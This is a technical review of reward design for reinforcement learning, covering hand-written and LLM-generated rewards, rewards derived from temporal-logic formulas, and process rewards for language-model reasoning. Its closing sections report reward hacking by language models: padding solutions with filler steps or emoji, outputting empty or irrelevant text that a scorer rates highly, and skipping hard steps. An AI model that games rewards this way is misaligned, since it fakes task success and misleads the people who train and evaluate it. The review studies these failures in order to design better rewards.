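OpenAI Five, which learned to play the team video game Dota 2, is a major success for hand-written rewards. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions, and ends when one side destroys the other's main building. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward that added signals for events such as collecting resources and characters dying. These signals were important for successful training. Team members who knew the game chose them at the start of the project and later made only minor changes.

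In April 2019 the system beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 games counted as wins because opponents abandoned them. Without those games, it is 99 per cent.

Berner and colleagues credit the result mainly to scale. The system trained for 180 days over ten months, using up to 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network. The network had a memory of earlier events. People scripted some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items, and the system supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

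Dota 2 probably made the reward safer. The system mostly played against copies of itself, and its reward was its own side's total minus the opponent's. A team that kept collecting resources when it should have been attacking would give its opponent a chance to win. The researchers could also measure success independently of the reward, by seeing whether the system beat human players. Although the game is long, it doesn't require players to earn these rewards in a fixed order, so the system's success is better evidence that hand-written rewards can work over many decisions than that they can enforce a sequence of stages.

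Results for simulated walking robots are mixed. In Berducci and colleagues' experiments, the expert's reward worked well on flat ground but poorly on rough ground. *HumanoidBench*, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, includes hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward on these tasks, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

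The researchers then wrote two simple policies to find out whether the reward or the learning was at fault. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the reward was at least partly at fault. A robot that must walk like a person needs a reward that includes more than forward movement and balance, or some other way to rule out strange gaits.

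### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward. The model wrote 16 candidate rewards as computer programs, and the system trained an agent with each one that ran. It then gave the model the best candidate, along with a summary of how its terms and the agent's true score had changed during training, and asked for 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

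The language model's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. The human rewards came from the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm used settings tuned for those rewards. But the search could test up to 400 candidates per task, and the study did not give people as many attempts. The search also needed a reliable true score to choose the best candidate. Like the computer search by Sorg and colleagues, it kept this score separate from the reward the agent received.

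Performance depends heavily on which candidate reward is chosen. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a later run of the same method on a simulated button-pressing task. The best of eight rewards from the first round produced an agent that succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

Generated rewards can also be simpler than human ones. *Text2Touch* (2025) tested generated rewards on a robot hand that manipulates objects using touch. In simulation, these rewards consistently outperformed the human-designed one, with about a quarter as many lines of code and a tenth as many variables.

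Tasks with several stages need more structure. *RMTL* (2026) used a vision-language model, which can score how well an image matches a written description, to reward a robot for grasping an object. When the description covered only the final goal, the reward hardly changed as the robot made progress. Separate descriptions for approaching, aligning and grasping gave a reward that rose within each stage, and the robot could learn from it. The robot still had to start training close to the goal and gradually move to harder starting positions. In Popov and colleagues' Lego experiments, changing the starting positions also helped, without any change to the reward.

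*LEACL* (2026) uses a language model to write a curriculum for long manipulation tasks, a series of training tasks that lead up to the full one. The agent receives rewards only for completing tasks. The paper warns that dense rewards may conflict with the true goal. This removes the hand-written intermediate rewards, but the success of training depends on the curriculum.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods for generating rewards, giving each the same amount of agent training. One method, REvolve, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and the others performed similarly. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped. These included showing the model a summary of its feedback and keeping the version of the agent saved when its own reward was highest during training. Extra rounds of revision brought smaller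 and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. In a simulated care task, a robot trained with a generated reward scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also watched videos and rated how fully the agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for a robot arm handling objects (0.78), but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid robot (0.26). The study was small, but a plausible explanation for the care result is that video does not show how hard a robot is pressing. A language model that judges success from video would probably have the same difficulty.

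### Testing the effect of mission length

None of these studies varies the number of steps in a mission while holding the designer's effort fixed. Li and colleagues increased the number of goals from one to three, but they also added an obstacle and made the runs longer. They did not report how much work went into each reward.

Booth and colleagues came closest to testing how hand-written rewards perform as tasks grow. They checked the same rewards with food and water at different distances, and the share of valid rewards fell from 83 per cent at the shortest distance to 47 per cent at the longest. This tests the effect of longer journeys between the same two places, which is only part of what makes a task long. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) measured how long people took to design rewards, but compared designing for one environment at a time with designing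 for several at once. Levina and colleagues varied the number of boxes a robot had to collect, but they were testing learning methods and did not study designers.

One direct test would be to give designers an hour each to write rewards for missions of two, four or eight ordered steps, then count how many of the rewards make completing the mission the best policy. Having language models write the rewards would make the test easier to run, because the experimenter could fix the number of candidate rewards and the amount of training for each.

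## Does deriving the reward from a formula remove the fragility?

Deriving the reward from a formula means the designer no longer has to balance hand-written stage bonuses, but other numbers can still be wrong. One main method builds an automaton from the formula and rewards the agent when the automaton accepts the run, which gives the agent little guidance. The other rewards the run's robustness, which can rank runs badly. To help agents learn long tasks, researchers often add guidance back, with weights they choose by hand.

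### Rewarding acceptance

Rewarding acceptance is simple for a mission that ends. The automaton for the corridor formula has the same stages as the reward machine, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the accepting stage. This removes the stage bonuses and the shortcuts they allowed, but the reward is still sparse, and discounting can still make the robot prefer fast, unreliable routes.

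Missions that never end are harder because no finite part of a run can show whether the robot has satisfied the formula. For example, a patrol robot might have to keep returning to $A$ forever, written $G\,F\,A$ in LTL. The automaton therefore needs a different test. A Büchi automaton marks some transitions as accepting, and it accepts a run that takes such transitions infinitely often. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of sets, and each pair consists of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often.

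In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues turned each Rabin pair $i$ into a reward:

$$\rho_i = \begin{cases} -R_- & \text{for a bad transition} \\ R_+ & \text{for a good transition} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis* (Sadigh et al., 2014) translates the formula into a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of good and bad state sets. For each pair, it defines a reward for visiting good states and a penalty for visiting bad ones. The paper claims that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy will also satisfy it with certainty, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor high enough. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show that this method can miss the best policy.

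For example, suppose a robot starts in $A$ or $B$ at random and must eventually settle in either one for good. It can always succeed by staying where it is. It can also take a one-way door, which leads to the other location with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. The automaton has one pair for $A$ and one for $B$, and in the pair for $A$, every step outside $A$ is bad. Under a reward based on that pair, a robot that starts in $B$ receives the same penalty there as in the dead end, so its best option is to try the door. The robot then succeeds in only 55 per cent of all runs. The pair for $B$ has the same fault in reverse, and no penalty or discount factor corrects either one.

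*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to turn the Rabin condition into a suitable reward. Hahn and colleagues instead use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton may require a guess about how the run will continue, after which it is deterministic. The agent makes that guess as an extra action. The automaton has no bad transitions to penalise, so the reward only has to reflect whether accepting transitions keep occurring.

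Giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition could again favour frequent rewards over reliable success. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to accept every ten steps with one that accepts at every step in half of its runs and never in the other half. They fix the problem by ending the run with a small probability $1 - \zeta$ after each accepting transition, and giving the agent a reward of 1 only when the run ends this way. A run that keeps accepting will eventually end this way, so the expected reward is 1 for the reliable policy and 0.5 for the unreliable one.

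The designer has to choose $\zeta$. A run that accepts five times and then fails has a 41 per cent chance of the reward if $\zeta$ is 0.9, but only a 5 per cent chance if it is 0.99. With $\zeta = 0.99$, however, the reliable policy needs 100 accepting transitions on average, or about 1,000 steps, before it receives a reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues later acknowledged, in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), that the rewards come very late and require long training runs. They proposed a shaping method equivalent to an unusual form of discounting.

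Bozkurt and colleagues describe a related scheme with two discount factors. The agent receives a reward of $r$ in each accepting state, where the discount factor is $1 - r$. In other states it receives nothing and the discount factor is $1 - r^2$, so waiting costs little. For Hahn and colleagues' two policies, counting from the first accepting state, the returns are:

| $r$ | Certain to accept, every ten steps | Accepts at every step, in half of runs |
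|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

With $r = 0.2$, the agent still prefers the unreliable policy. If the reliable policy accepted only every 100 steps, its return would be 0.15 with $r = 0.1$ and 0.51 with $r = 0.01$. The right value of $r$ therefore depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know at the start.

### What can an agent learn from a formula?

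An agent that doesn't know its environment can't always learn to satisfy a formula, however well the reward is designed. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy. Given a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm should find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, after a finite number of samples. That number may depend on the size of the environment but not on its unknown probabilities.

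Such a guarantee is provably possible only for formulas whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. Neither "eventually $A$" nor "always avoid $B$" qualifies, because a robot that hasn't reached $A$ may still reach it later, and one that has avoided $B$ so far may still enter it. The result holds even if the agent has a memory and can sample transitions from any state it chooses.

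Their example has two environments that look identical at first. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ and action 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability. In the other, the actions are swapped. Nothing happens the rest of the time. An agent that keeps choosing the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, but until it has seen one of the rare transitions, it can only guess which action is right. If $p$ is one in a million, the agent has only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a rare transition in 10,000 attempts. More attempts would help, but for any fixed number of attempts, $p$ can be so small that the agent will probably still be guessing at the end.

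A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has only 20 moves, the right action reaches the goal with a probability of about 0.00002 and the wrong one never does, so both are nearly optimal. Discounting has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal is also worth about 0.00002 at the start. An algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal discounted return because rare events in the distant future hardly affect it, whereas in the formula without a deadline those events determine which action is better.

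This difference also limits how faithfully a discounted reward can represent a formula. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that discounted reward machines can't represent every LTL formula if the environment stays fixed. For any discount factor below 1, for example, a reliable route can be so long that a short, unreliable one has a higher return. They also prove that "eventually reach" and "always avoid" have no translation to discounted rewards that tolerates small errors, even if the translation may change the environment. Independently of Yang and colleagues, they proved a weaker version of the result on learning.

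Average reward has no discount factor, so distant events keep their full weight. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward machine with finite memory can translate any LTL formula into an average reward without losing optimality. A reward that ignores the agent's earlier actions can't always do this. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the same approach for tasks that never end.

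This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because the designer can't tell from convergence in the limit when the policy has become good enough. They point out that average-reward learning itself has no guarantee after a finite number of steps without further assumptions about the environment. They also describe methods like the one with $\zeta$ as matching LTL exactly only in a limit that no one can reach.

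| Work | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues | Finite environment, $\zeta$ approaching 1 | The reward approaches the probability of success |
| Yang and colleagues | Unknown and unrestricted probabilities, finitely many samples | A guarantee only for formulas that a fixed number of steps settles |
| Alur and colleagues | Discounted rewards | No exact translation of all LTL, and no error-tolerant one even for "eventually" or "always" |
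| Le and colleagues | Average reward, finite memory, unlimited learning time | An exact translation, and convergence in the limit |

The negative results matter most for missions without a deadline. In the corridor with a limit of 20 moves, 20 steps are always enough to determine whether the formula is satisfied. An undiscounted reward for completion then matches the formula exactly, and a robot that can observe the stage and the clock has a guarantee that it can learn a nearly optimal policy. It may still need a very large number of samples, since the bound on that number can depend on the formula.

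### Rewarding robustness

Robustness seems to offer the guidance that a yes-or-no reward lacks, because a run that fails narrowly scores higher than one that fails badly. But it depends on the whole run, and its minimum and maximum rules can hide progress. In the corridor, with the same robustness values as in the funnel example, the full formula gives these scores:

| Run from cell 9 | Robustness |
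|---|---|
| Go to cell 7 and stop | $-4.5$ |
| Go to $A$ and stop | $-4.5$ |
| Go to $A$, return to cell 7 and stop | $-4.5$ |
| Go to $A$, return to cell 8 and stop | $-3.5$ |
| Go to $A$, then $B$ | 0.5 |

A robot that stops in cell 7 is five cells from both locations. If it continues to $A$, it completes half of the mission, but its score doesn't change because $B$ is farther away. The score improves only 11 moves after the robot leaves cell 7, when it has visited $A$ and returned to cell 8. An agent that learns by trying slightly longer runs would therefore get no higher score for reaching $A$.

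The units of measurement matter too. Suppose a robot must stop within half a metre of a shelf and stay below a speed limit. The first run ends 0.2 metres too far away, and the second breaks the speed limit by 0.3 metres per second. With distances in metres, the runs score $-0.2$ and $-0.3$, so the first is better. With distances in centimetres and speeds still in metres per second, the first run scores $-20$ and is much worse. Li and colleagues had to rescale their gripper measurements for this reason.

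Averaging creates another problem, because Bozkurt and colleagues warn that maximising expected robustness can favour a policy that does very well in a few runs and often violates the formula in the rest. For example, a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 averages 0.1. A policy that succeeds with a margin of 1.5 in 30 per cent of runs and fails by 0.4 in the others averages 0.17, so the agent would choose it even though it fails most of the time.

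### Assigning times to subgoals

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) argue that STL tasks are hard to learn mainly because the formula leaves open when each event should happen. A formula may require a robot to visit $A$ and $B$ within the next 160 steps without fixing the times or the order. Their method breaks the formula into places to reach, places to stay in and places to avoid. It then assigns each subgoal a time, such as step 35 for $A$ and step 120 for $B$, and trains a policy to follow the schedule.

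The program searches for good schedules during training. It draws half of them at random and 40 per cent with a search guided by the agent's own estimates of the return. The remaining 10 per cent come from a store of the best schedules so far. The agent can see the time, its progress through the subgoals and whether it has broken any prohibition. Its reward has four weighted terms:

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{progress}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{success}} + \lambda_4 R_{\text{inv}}$$

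The reward has terms for closeness to the current subgoal, completing a subgoal, completing the whole task and breaking a prohibition. At the end of the run, the agent also receives the run's robustness.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks in each of five simulated environments, with seven random seeds. The full method succeeded in 86 per cent of tests with a quadrotor and 62 per cent with a four-legged robot, where most other methods stayed below 10 per cent. In the simplest environment, a point moving in a plane, it succeeded in 88 per cent of tests and the best competitor in 84 per cent. The test favoured the competitors, which had ten attempts from each starting position and kept the run with the highest robustness, while the new method had only one attempt.

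Removing parts of the method in the simplest environment shows where the improvement came from:

| What the agent sees about its history | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Robustness only | 11.7% |
| Time and flags | Robustness and penalty | 46.9% |
| Time and flags | Robustness, penalty and distance | 84.6% |
| Time only | Robustness, penalty and distance | 47.5% |
| Neither | Robustness, penalty and distance | 11.4% |
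| Everything | All terms | 89.0% |

The agent needed both the record of its progress and the extra reward terms. Robustness alone, which needs no hand-set weights, produced little success.

Meng and colleagues set the distance weight to 0.5 and the weights for progress and success to 20 each. They varied the penalty by environment, using 3 in three environments, 3.5 for a wheeled robot and 1.5 for the four-legged one.

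Weights like these can bring back the corridor stall. Suppose the robot receives 0.5 times the robustness for its current subgoal at each step, plus 20 for reaching $A$ on schedule, 20 for reaching $B$ and 20 for completing the mission. Ignoring discounting and the final robustness reward, the robot loses 25 in distance rewards by walking from $A$ to $B$, well below the total bonus of 60. If $B$ were 20 cells away instead of ten, it would lose 100. The robot would then do better to arrive at $A$ too late for the visit to count, and stay there. Nothing in the results suggests that the simulated robots did this, but a designer who used the same weights on a larger map would have to check for it.

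The method is also not guaranteed to find the best policy. Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five time variables to assign, and they say it may not efficiently handle formulas that contain "or" or "always eventually".

### Reward machines for STL

Bozkurt and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their reward machine keeps a list of stages with clocks, and the reward depends on how much of the list is in accepting stages. They account for margins by imagining noise in the measurements. If the robot is just inside a region, the machine might treat it as inside with probability 0.6 and outside with probability 0.4, and divide the reward in those proportions. A robot farther inside therefore receives more, but the reward at each step never exceeds $r$, so a few excellent runs can't outweigh many failures.

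A policy with the maximum return of 1 is certain to satisfy the formula, but this guarantee doesn't extend to policies with lower returns. When a formula requires two things at once, the machine divides the reward between them, so a robot that permanently fails one requirement can still earn half of the reward by meeting the other. Its policy would have a return of about 0.5 despite never satisfying the formula, while a policy that meets both requirements in 40 per cent of runs and neither in the rest would have a return of only 0.4. If no policy can succeed every time, the agent may therefore choose one that never succeeds.

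The experiments used five simulated control tasks. In the easier version, a cart or robot arm had to reach one region and then another without leaving the safe area. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either region. The researchers compared their machine with agents that received robustness as a reward and had either a window of past observations or a neural network with memory.

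On the easier version, the reward machine quickly led to policies that always succeeded, and it beat the other methods in four of the five environments. Once the time limit applied, the other methods did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near complete success. A version of the machine that ignored margins succeeded nearly as often but usually with smaller margins, so robustness was not what made the agent succeed in these tasks. The experiments used a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the two that the theory requires, so they don't test the guarantee.

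### Where hand-set weights return

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids the problem of units by giving every basic statement a value between 0 and 1. Its reward monitor is an automaton with registers, which store quantities such as the highest or lowest value so far. At each step, the agent receives the formula's value for the run up to that point, multiplied by a weight. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor can withhold all other rewards for the rest of the run.

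A continuous reward of this kind can still favour a plan that almost completes the task over one that completes it. Suppose one plan reaches a value of 0.9 on the third move and stays there, while another stays at 0.5 for 16 moves, then completes the task and has a value of 1 from the 17th move on. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first plan's return is at least 16.2 and the second's is 14.4.

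Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with yes-or-no monitors and with the hand-written rewards supplied with 12 standard environments. They measured task completion over the whole of training, so the results reflect the speed of learning as well as the final policy. Their monitors did better than the yes-or-no ones in 11 environments, but the hand-written rewards had the highest completion in nine, including 61 per cent against 29 per cent on a conveyor-belt task. Some hand-written rewards used information that was unavailable to the monitors, so the comparison was not entirely fair to them. Even so, the results show that a reward derived from a formula isn't automatically easier to learn from.

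The designer also has to choose how to measure each statement and how to weight each formula. For a task in which a cart must balance a pole and reach a goal, Adalat and Belardinelli gave balancing a weight of 4 and the goal a weight of 2. They found that in small grid worlds, a simple distance measure could mislead the agent because the measure ignored obstacles.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses signal temporal logic (STL) formulas to detect events and takes a weighted sum of the rewards from several reward machines. In one experiment, a cart balancing a pole had to visit region $A$ and then stay in region $B$. It received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching $A$ and 10 while in $B$. Some of the trained policies stayed near $A$ and collected about 800 in total, while successful ones collected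 about 3,000. The reward therefore favoured the intended behaviour over stalling near $A$, but some agents failed to learn it.

The researchers fixed this with a second machine that ended the run if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then succeeded. But someone had to notice the stall and choose those numbers, which is the same trial and error that designers use with hand-written rewards. In the same paper's driving task, the designers also adjusted rewards and penalties to set how strongly the car should prefer the right lane.

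### Wrong detections

Even a perfect translation of the formula depends on correct information about events. *Do It for HER* criticises earlier methods for treating event detection as a black box, which is prone to errors and makes formulas harder to interpret. In its example, a warehouse robot must be close to an object that has the right ID and weighs less than a set limit. Designers usually write separate code for each check. The paper puts the conditions directly into the formula, and a standard solver evaluates them. This prevents some programming mistakes, but the result can still be wrong if the scale or position sensor gives a bad reading.

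Random detector errors can change which plan is best. Suppose the corridor's detector falsely reports $A$ on one move in ten, wherever the robot is. A robot that heads for $A$, and turns back as soon as it gets a false report, has an expected return of 0.54. One that goes to cell 11, beside $B$, and waits there for a false report has an expected return of 0.65. The robot therefore does best to wait beside $B$ without ever visiting $A$.

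*Reward Machines for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes the agent can't observe the true stage directly and must estimate it from its history. The paper shows that simpler ways of handling uncertain detections can fail. An estimate based on several readings can correct occasional false reports, but it helps less when a sensor always reports $A$ in cell 8, because every new reading there repeats the mistake.

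### Wrong formulas

The formula may also fail to express what the designer wants. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked learners and researchers to translate between LTL formulas and English and to match formulas with runs. They found several recurring misconceptions about LTL.

Similar problems appear in papers on rewards. For the cart-pole task, Adalat and Belardinelli use "eventually always at the goal" to express that the cart should stay there. On a finite run, this formula is true whenever the cart is at the goal on the last step, even if it has only just arrived. Their monitor rewards the agent at every step, so the agent still has a reason to arrive early and stay. It would not have that reason if it were rewarded only at the end, based on whether the formula was true.

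Gómez Ruiz and colleagues describe one of their driving formulas, $F_{[0,85]}\,G_{[0,15]}\,\text{fast}$, as "always accelerates eventually". A car can satisfy it by driving fast for one stretch of 15 steps and slowly for the rest of the run. The researchers used this formula to evaluate trained agents, so a high score is weak evidence of how the car usually drove.

Mistakes can also enter through the definition of robustness. Bozkurt and colleagues printed a definition that takes the larger of two values for "and", where the standard rule takes the smaller. They calculated robustness with an existing tool, so the slip probably didn't affect their results. But under the printed rule, a corridor run that visited $B$, then $A$, then $B$ again would count as a success because it satisfies one half of the formula. A designer can catch errors like this before training by checking the formula and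 the program on a few short runs whose correct result is obvious.

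## Do step-by-step rewards fail in the same way for language models?

Language models find many of the same shortcuts as robots. When a developer adds up rewards for individual reasoning steps, the model learns to write filler steps, much as the corridor robot paces back and forth outside $B$. Capping the total reward removes the incentive for filler, but the model can still exploit errors in how the steps are scored.

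An outcome reward for a language model depends only on the result, such as whether the final answer is right or a program passes its tests. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning or, for an agent that uses tools such as a search engine, each turn. The scores often come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step is correct.

Language models largely avoid one of the corridor's difficulties. The robot in cell 9 could not tell whether it had already visited $A$, but a language model can read what it has written so far. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) therefore defines the state as the question plus all the earlier steps. A reward can then depend on those steps and still be Markov.

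### Why developers reward individual steps

*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that outcome rewards become sparse as tasks get longer because every step has to succeed, which is also the reason for robots. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes 20 steps in 12 per cent of attempts and 50 steps in 0.5 per cent. The paper adds that a reward of 0 does not show whether the agent chose the wrong tool at the start or mistyped a parameter in the last call.

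A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit. If an agent makes 49 useful tool calls and one fatal mistake, training discourages all 50 equally. If every answer in the group fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

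An outcome reward also ignores how the agent reached its answer. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give the example of a medical agent that skips a required check for contraindications. They would not call its work correct even if its recommendation were right.

### Earning rewards with filler

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested summed step rewards on mathematics problems. To label the steps for their process reward model, they had a language model continue each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward of 5 for a right answer plus a score of at most 1 for each step.

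| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Right answers and summed step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the questions |
| Right answers and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |

Adding the step scores made the model worse than before training. Its solutions grew longer, and by the end some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, it wrote five steps such as "Solve" without doing the work they named. These five steps earned 4.78 in total, almost as much as a right answer. The model then added many more filler steps with lower scores, and the whole solution earned 146.

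Gao and colleagues also checked whether the reward itself was at fault. They took correct solutions and added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a step in the middle. The altered solutions received much higher rewards than the originals, so the model had learned what the reward encouraged. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step did not reliably prevent this.

Two separate faults contributed. The process reward model gave positive scores to nonsense, which a better model might avoid. But even a model that judged correctness perfectly would accept true statements that do nothing to solve the problem, and each one would add to a summed reward.

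Normalising the scores only delayed the decline, so a developer who stopped after two passes would have missed it.

### Rewarding differences between steps

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, gives a reward of 0 to every step that scores above a threshold and a negative reward to the rest, so extra steps can't raise the total. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. If $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and there are $K$ steps, the rewards are

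$$r_1 - r_2,\quad r_2 - r_3,\quad \ldots,\quad r_{K-2} - r_{K-1},\quad r_{K-1},\quad 0.$$

These add up to $r_1$ however many steps the model writes, which resembles the cancellation in potential-based shaping. But training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, and under Delta those add up to the step's own score, $r_k$. With a true potential that is zero at the end and no discounting, they instead add up to minus the potential of the text before step $k$. The model can no longer change that text, so the potential can't affect which step is best.

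Delta can favour a step that is less likely to lead to a right answer. Suppose one possible step scores 0.9 and leads to a right answer 60 per cent of the time, while another scores 0.4 and does so 68 per cent of the time. With a reward of 5 for a right answer, Delta credits the first step with $0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9$ and the second with $0.4 + 3.4 = 3.8$.

Both repairs stopped the collapse. Accuracy reached 30.3 per cent with Clip, 30.7 per cent with Delta and 31.4 per cent with both, compared with 30.6 per cent when rewarding only right answers. Combining the repairs raised accuracy on this test by 0.2 to 0.9 points for five of six models and lowered it by 0.4 points for the sixth. Adding the repaired step rewards to the outcome reward therefore made little difference.

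Researchers can use a true potential with language models instead. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the familiar conditions and allows the potential to depend on the whole history. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version for runs of fixed length and contrasts it with rewards for particular patterns of action, which can change the best policy. In its experiments, the potential was zero everywhere and only the final result was rewarded.

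*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) observes that when a training method compares whole answers, the differences in potential reduce to the score of the finished response. If the final potential is zero, as the theorem requires, every answer to the same question receives the same total from these differences. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the potential has no effect. If the final potential is not zero, it acts as a second outcome reward. *PGPO* (2026) avoids this by using differences in estimated potential to assign credit to individual steps, but the original theorem concerns added rewards and does not by itself cover that use.

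### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum itself. They define the value of a solution as its lowest step score:

$$G = \min(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n).$$

If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the model adds ten filler steps that score 0.5 each, the sum rises from 2.0 to 7.0 but the minimum stays at 0.2. In training, steps up to and including the weakest one receive this minimum as their return, and later steps receive nothing.

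They trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model based on human judgements of individual steps. In the main comparison, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five tests had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. The model had learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it, because the opening steps scored well and the attempted calculations often contained errors. Similarly, the corridor robot stalls beside $A$ because going on brings larger losses than staying put.

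With the minimum, the same model averaged 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent from rewarding right answers alone. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 per cent, a five-point advantage over rewarding right answers alone, but one of the five tests, AMC23, accounts for nine-tenths of that advantage. On the other two models, the advantage was 3.8 and 2.7 points.

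The robustness of an "always" requirement is also a minimum, so if $r_k$ measures how correct step $k$ is, $G$ is the robustness of "every step is correct". Both measures rise only when the weakest point improves, and repetition doesn't raise either.

A mission formula normally includes an "eventually" requirement as well as an "always" requirement, so a run that does nothing fails. The minimum over step scores has no "eventually" requirement, so a response that does nothing can still score well. After 270 updates without answer checks, Cheng and colleagues' model began to produce empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday", and the process reward model scored them highly. The process reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. Robustness in the earlier robot tasks was calculated from measured distances, whereas these scores are one model's estimates and can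 be badly wrong on unfamiliar text.

The program also only approximates the minimum. It takes a weighted average in which low scores count for much more, and a number called the temperature controls how much more. At the paper's temperature of 0.1, the ten filler steps in the example would still raise the result from 0.20 to 0.30, though this is far less than they would raise the sum.

Cheng and colleagues report that a model trained with process rewards needed only about 30 per cent as many updates to match the accuracy of one rewarded only for right answers. Counting updates can make a process reward look more efficient than it is, because producing the step scores also takes computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* tested a reward that scores each step by sampling continuations from it. The continuations took 91 per cent of all the tokens generated, or about ten for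 every token of the solution. The step reward was ahead after equal numbers of updates, but it finished 14.3 percentage points behind ordinary GRPO for the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind for the same training time. Cheng and colleagues' scorer doesn't sample continuations during training, so it should need much less computation.

### Averages and shares of correct steps

Dividing by the number of steps limits the reward but creates other incentives. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, test a reward of

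$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is the scorer's verdict on the whole solution, either 0 or 1. A solution with one wrong step out of four earns 0.30 from the first term. If the model splits the correct part into 15 small steps, it earns 0.375 for the same reasoning. Rahman and colleagues' best reported result, an average of 47.4 per cent on six mathematics tests, came from rewarding only the verdict. Training on known right answers gave 43.9 per cent.

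A model can also raise its share of correct steps by leaving out the difficult ones. *FAPO* (2025) describes a reward based on the proportion of correct steps before the first error. The reward helped early in training, but progress then stalled as the model began to skip parts of its reasoning.

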